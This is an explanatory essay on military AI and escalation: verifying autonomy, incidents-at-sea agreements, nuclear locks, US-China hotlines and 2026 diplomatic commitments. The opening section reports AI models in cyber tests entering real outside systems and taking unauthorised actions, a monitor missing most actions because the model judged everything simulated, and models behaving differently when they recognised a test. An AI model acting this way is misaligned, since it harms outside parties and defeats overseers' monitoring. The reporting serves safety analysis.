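In 2026 AI models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet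 access and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

No weapons were involved, and in Anthropic's four incidents the models were still trying to complete the exercise. But suppose a military tests an automated cyber defence and the program disables a real server belonging to a rival's navy. The rival would see an attack and have no way of knowing that it came from a test.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. For a military test, isolation should mean no physical connection to outside networks, no live ammunition, and separate command codes so that a real weapon rejects a test order. Someone outside the test team should check these safeguards before each run.

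In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, extra evidence that the target was a real business barely changed how often one model carried on, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Test instructions should therefore state what is off limits. In another incident, a monitoring program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the program could not read that reasoning, it flagged about half.

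The incidents also raise doubts about how well any simulation predicts behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the conditions artificially, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82 per cent for the worst model. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. An AI adviser might likewise recommend a nuclear threat in an obvious game but not in a real crisis, or the other way round, and running the same artificial test 30,000 times wouldn't show which.

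### Experiments still to run

Most of the missing evidence wouldn't require a new weapon or a rival's cooperation:

- *Software from teams that can't see each other's work.* Ten universities each write a controller for a simulated patrol boat, test it against guessed opponents and predict how often it will get into a firefight. The organisers then run all 45 pairings. The gap between prediction and result would show how much testing in isolation misses.
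- *Restraint measures, separately and together.* Engineers switch the evidence rule, the weaker replies and the shot limit on and off in all eight combinations. They run each against four kinds of opponent, including one that knows the rules, and count boats lost as well as shots fired. At 30,000 encounters for each pairing, a thousand computers would need about 20 days.
- *Operators and rare mistakes.* Naval officers supervise 2, 10 and 50 simulated boats on different days, and a boat fires by mistake once in a long watch. The researchers measure how long the officers take to understand the shot and whether they manage to stop the next one.
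- *AI advisers with human teams.* Researchers randomly give some teams of officials an AI adviser and others only a human staff. If an adviser cut the share of teams that recommend a strike from 50 to 25 per cent, about 58 teams in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams in total, so several war colleges would probably have to share the work.
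- *Calming instructions on current models.* Researchers repeat Elbaum and Panter's study with newer models and 300 games per version, add instructions that encourage aggression, and score whether each nation achieves its goals.
- *Better records for leaders.* Officials in a wargame receive either two contradictory logs or the same logs with raw sensor recordings. The comparison would show whether a good recorder makes retaliation less likely, or whether leaders distrust the rival's data whatever it contains.
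- *Predictions against experience.* A navy publishes, or at least records, how many harmless swerves it expects its boats to misread in their first year, and then counts the near misses. During that year the boats would need a person's approval to fire, so that a bad prediction didn't cost anybody a boat.

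## What can rivals agree on without seeing each other's software?

Rivals can agree on rules for their machines' observable behavior, on warning each other about deployments, and on a way to explain accidents. They have no reliable way to check how autonomous a weapon is. The United States and China have endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions, but they have no agreed rule for when an uncrewed boat may fire. They have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though China has often left American calls unanswered in past crises.

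### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Suppose the patrol boats' owners sign a treaty under which no boat may fire until a person approves the shot. An inspector who boards boat B finds a gun, cameras, a radio and a computer. A remotely controlled boat needs the same equipment, so the inspector can't tell from it whether a person or a program decides when to fire. The answer depends on the code, and possibly on a single setting.

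Reading a rival's code would show only what software it was using that day. Inspections work only when cheating takes longer than the gap between visits, and software can be replaced quickly.

Boat B's owner also has good reason to refuse to share the boat's code, since a rival could learn from it how to trick the boat. A neutral inspector would reduce this risk, but both sides' spies would then have a reason to target the inspector.

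Watching from outside isn't enough either. If boat B always waits 20 seconds before it reacts, a person may be deciding, or a timer may be running.

| What a rival wants to know | How it could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many boats there are | Satellite pictures of ports and shipyards | What software they run |
| Where they operate | Radar, patrols and advance notice | What their orders are |
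| What an exercise involves | Advance notice and invited observers | Which settings the boats would use in a war |
| How a boat behaves near others | Cameras and radar on its own vessels | How the boat would behave after an update |
| What happened in a clash | Comparing both sides' records | Whether each record was accurate to begin with |
| Whether a person approved a shot | No reliable method yet | Who or what decided |
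| What a boat treats as a target | No method that keeps the code secret | The target list and the settings |

Records of a clash are more useful if neither side can alter them afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealing the records of each attack with cryptography. For the patrol boats, it could work like this:

1. After each encounter, the owner's computer calculates a *hash* of the boat's log. This is a short string of characters that would change completely if anyone altered the log.
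2. The owner sends the hash to the rival, which can't work out the log from it.
3. If the two sides later disagree about the encounter, the owner shows the log to the rival or to a panel that both trust.
4. The panel calculates the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the log since the owner sent the hash.

The owner reveals nothing about the hundreds of undisputed encounters. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate when the boat made it, since a dishonest owner could program the boat to record an approval that no person gave.

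### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed and crowded each other, and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan two days in a row. The two governments began negotiating that year and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

The agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, and gave the navies ways to announce submarines and ship movements, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Captains were not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, for example. The two navies also met regularly to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or their weapons.

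John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Some of the decline may have had other causes. Under the agreement, each navy could see for itself whether the other was complying, and neither had to reveal secrets or give up ships.

Rules like these are called *confidence-building measures*. They are usually voluntary, and they reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, argues that they can lower tensions while still hedging against a rival that really is aggressive. That makes them easier to defend than unilateral restraint, which gives a state nothing in return if its rival doesn't hold back too.

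The comparison with uncrewed boats is imperfect because captains in 1972 had hundreds of sailors aboard and strong reasons to avoid a collision, while the owner of an uncrewed boat may be willing to risk one. The 1972 agreement also may not cover drones. During the 2023 collision over the Black Sea, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have broken the agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft.

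The agreement also applied only on the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters Moscow claimed. The United States was asserting a right of passage there, and a rule about good seamanship couldn't settle that dispute. The patrol boats also meet in disputed water.

Finally, software needs a specific distance where a captain can use judgement. If boat A approaches at 15 metres a second and the duty officer needs 90 seconds to assess it, the officer has to start when boat A is at least 1,350 metres away. If both boats are approaching each other at that speed, the distance doubles to 2,700 metres. A separation rule based on these figures would give the officer time to deal with a boat that might ram or explode, but not with a missile.

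The United States and China already have a similar consultation agreement, from 1998, and similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air, from 2014. But their ships and aircraft have continued to have dangerous encounters. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, criticises using US-Soviet agreements as a template, partly because China sees the United States as causing the deterioration in relations.

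### Electronic locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is an electronic lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. American officials also publicised the basic idea, partly because they hoped Soviet planners would adopt it.

Helping an enemy this way made sense because the United States would also be safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a nuclear weapon, and the lock didn't increase a weapon's range or explosive power. Washington could share the principle and keep the engineering secret, which mattered because somebody who knew the design might find a way around it.

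The Soviet Union developed its own locks. It is hard to tell how much the American hint contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of their officers' control. Outsiders also could not check that anyone used the locks properly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the air force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the air force denied it.

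Some designs for autonomous weapons could benefit a rival in the same way. The United States could publish the idea of a boat that stops firing when it no longer receives permission, while keeping its codes, frequencies and time limits secret. If China copied the idea, a Chinese commander would have a better chance of calling off a mistaken attack.

This wouldn't address the most likely problem, though. A nuclear lock prevents unauthorized use, while boat B is authorized to fire and may misread a swerve. Safety is also harder to separate from fighting power in software than in a lock. A program that is better at telling fishing boats from warships makes fewer mistakes, but is also better at finding warships to sink.

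Horowitz and Scharre raise a similar problem with sharing methods for testing military AI. A rival with better tests would have fewer accidents, but its weapons would also work better in a war. They do not settle which danger is greater. For the patrol boats, it makes sense to share ways to stop a weapon but keep target recognition secret.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal is an *autonomous incidents agreement*, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They argue that rivals can see how a machine behaves even if they can't see its code. The agreement would set rules for encounters, especially at sea and in the air. It could also require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas and give their militaries a way to consult each other, possibly including a hotline.

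For the patrol boats, the rules might require each boat to stay at least 1,350 metres from the other side's boats, turn right if one comes closer, and keep its gun pointed away from them. If boat A swerved around a net a long way off, boat B would have much less reason to treat the swerve as an attack. If boat A kept coming, boat B's owner would have clear evidence that it had broken the rules, whatever its software was doing.

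Ideally, the rules would enforce themselves because breaking them hurts the side that does it. For example, an army that kills prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could also act without an agreement by announcing that its boats will fire back if anyone fires at them. If every state did this and none let its machines shoot first, nobody would have a reason to start a fight. The arrangement would still fail if a boat misclassified sun glint as gunfire.

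Rules are much less likely to survive if obeying them is dangerous. Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this in the First World War risked being sunk, and the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. An order to keep a distance would probably be abandoned too once two navies were fighting, so the agreement suits peacetime and the early part of a crisis.

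Even a limited rule can be worth having. Agreements between China and India discourage the use of firearms along their disputed border. They didn't prevent a deadly clash there in 2020, but the soldiers mostly fought without guns. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll down.

They also discuss two additions that sound simpler than they are:

- *Markings.* A boat could use lights, paint or a radio signal to show how autonomous it is. But its owner could lie, and one boat may switch between several modes. A rival that trusted a signal and misunderstood it could be in more danger than one that had no signal at all.
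- *Areas without autonomous weapons.* Rivals could keep such weapons out of the places where a clash is most likely. But a government may fear that staying out weakens its claim to the territory. Such a ban is easiest where both sides already accept that the area is in dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called in 2020 for US-Chinese confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement. CNAS (2024) recommends amending existing US-Chinese agreements to cover uncrewed systems, which should be easier than negotiating a new treaty. It also found that successful measures of this kind have been rare.

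### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A rule about keeping a distance doesn't help in cyberspace, where a rival may not see an intruder. In September 2026, two participants in a long-running unofficial US-Chinese dialogue published proposals for this problem. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

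Neither country could check from outside whether a person had approved an attack on its networks. A complete ban on such attacks would be easier to monitor, because any damage would be a violation no matter who or what ordered it. But it would be harder to agree on, since states want to spy on these networks and the victim may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Sisson's rule would still make a government responsible for setting up its systems so that software couldn't start such an attack alone.

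Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, one side could use the phrase for an officer who approves each target, and the other for an officer who switches on a swarm. The American and Chinese teams in the dialogue have already written separate lists of AI terms so that each could understand what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. A useful joint definition would have to settle questions such as how long the officer has to decide and whether one approval can cover several targets.

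His third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The message might be false, but it would give the other side a reason to wait while it looked for evidence.

### Would Beijing answer?

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998, and agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe what happened when American officials tried to reach Beijing in a crisis:

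| Year | Event | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft mistakenly bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them |
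| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | A Chinese general took a call from America's top general, who reassured him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | American defence leaders couldn't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call |

The 2020 call suggests that Beijing will talk when it fears an imminent American attack and wants reassurance. Most of the other cases followed events China wanted to protest or exploit. American and Soviet leaders, by contrast, used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War.

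Freeman and McFarland's title comes from a Chinese objection that hotlines are like seat belts for speeding drivers, because they make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain an advantage, and a quick call might waste those chances. Junior Chinese officials can't respond until senior leaders have settled on a position, which may take days.

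A 12-hour delay would be far too long for the patrol boats, which could empty their guns in 40 seconds. A hotline couldn't stop that first exchange of fire. It might prevent a second, but 12 hours would also be too long for a minister who has to decide by evening whether to retaliate.

Freeman and McFarland discuss a better design, a text channel that lets an official confirm receipt without making a formal reply, so the official doesn't have to improvise or commit the government to anything. Boat B's owner could report that the shot was a mistake and the boat was withdrawing, and would know that somebody had received the message. Freeman and McFarland also recommend keeping unofficial contacts between experts and retired officers, which helped pass on China's fears in 2020.

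### What governments have accepted

The broadest written commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Its voluntary measures include testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it mostly doesn't bind the near-peer rivals, even politically.

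In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account of their meeting. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the commitment covers decisions to use nuclear weapons but not the wider use of AI in nuclear command systems.

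Presidents Trump and Xi added two commitments in September 2026: a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed them in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The fact sheet's sentence on the channel doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for replying.

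Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that it is more useful to judge these steps as confidence-building measures, which could make the rivals' behaviour less opaque and help prevent inadvertent or accidental escalation. They aren't arms control, because they don't slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, the new channel should be judged by whether both governments use it after something goes wrong.

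When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, any commitment on military AI was oral. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but the account doesn't describe an agreement on military decisions.

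Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two very different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major" military actions. A patrol boat's first shot is a military decision, but hardly anyone would call it a major action. If the agreement covers only major actions, both boats could fire without human approval. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

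| Commitment | Form | Main gap for escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Written and voluntary | China and Russia haven't joined |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Written account of a meeting | Leaves out AI in nuclear warning and advice |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Written announcements | No published procedure for using the channel |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | An American official's account | Unclear which military decisions need a human |

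More ambitious agreements look unlikely for now. INSS's *To Prevent a Great Power War* (2026) summarises Tom Lynch's argument that the conditions for US-Chinese arms control don't currently exist, though modest confidence-building could prepare for it. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate, but has suggested that the US and China discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, 2026).

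### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Its review conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate. According to Anews, a group of government experts will develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Safak reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", although AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the chosen word as "elaborate". The change matters because governments can work on a text for two years without having agreed to negotiate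 a treaty.

The main positions were:

- *Russia* opposed binding rules. Diplomats accused its delegation of dragging out the talks, according to a Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine.
- *The United States* also opposed binding rules, but diplomats said that it looked for a statement everyone could accept. It told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control.
- *China* was among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, according to the same report.
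- *Treaty supporters* included more than 100 states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted countries to agree on a treaty within a year.

China may give up little by taking its position. The ban it proposed in 2022 was so narrow that it would have covered hardly any weapon now in service. The American position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks. RBC-Ukraine had reported in late September that the United States and Russia removed from a draft UN text a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

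Campaigners wanted much more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Treaty supporters could try to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto, but they couldn't make either country join.

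Even a binding treaty might do little about escalation. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states could regulate. That law exists mainly to protect civilians and limit suffering in war. An armed, uncrewed boat that sinks another far out at sea harms no civilians and may cause no human suffering, but it could still start a war. If the treaty required a person to control each attack, that would help with this danger too, but each navy would still have to take its rival's word that a person had approved the shot.
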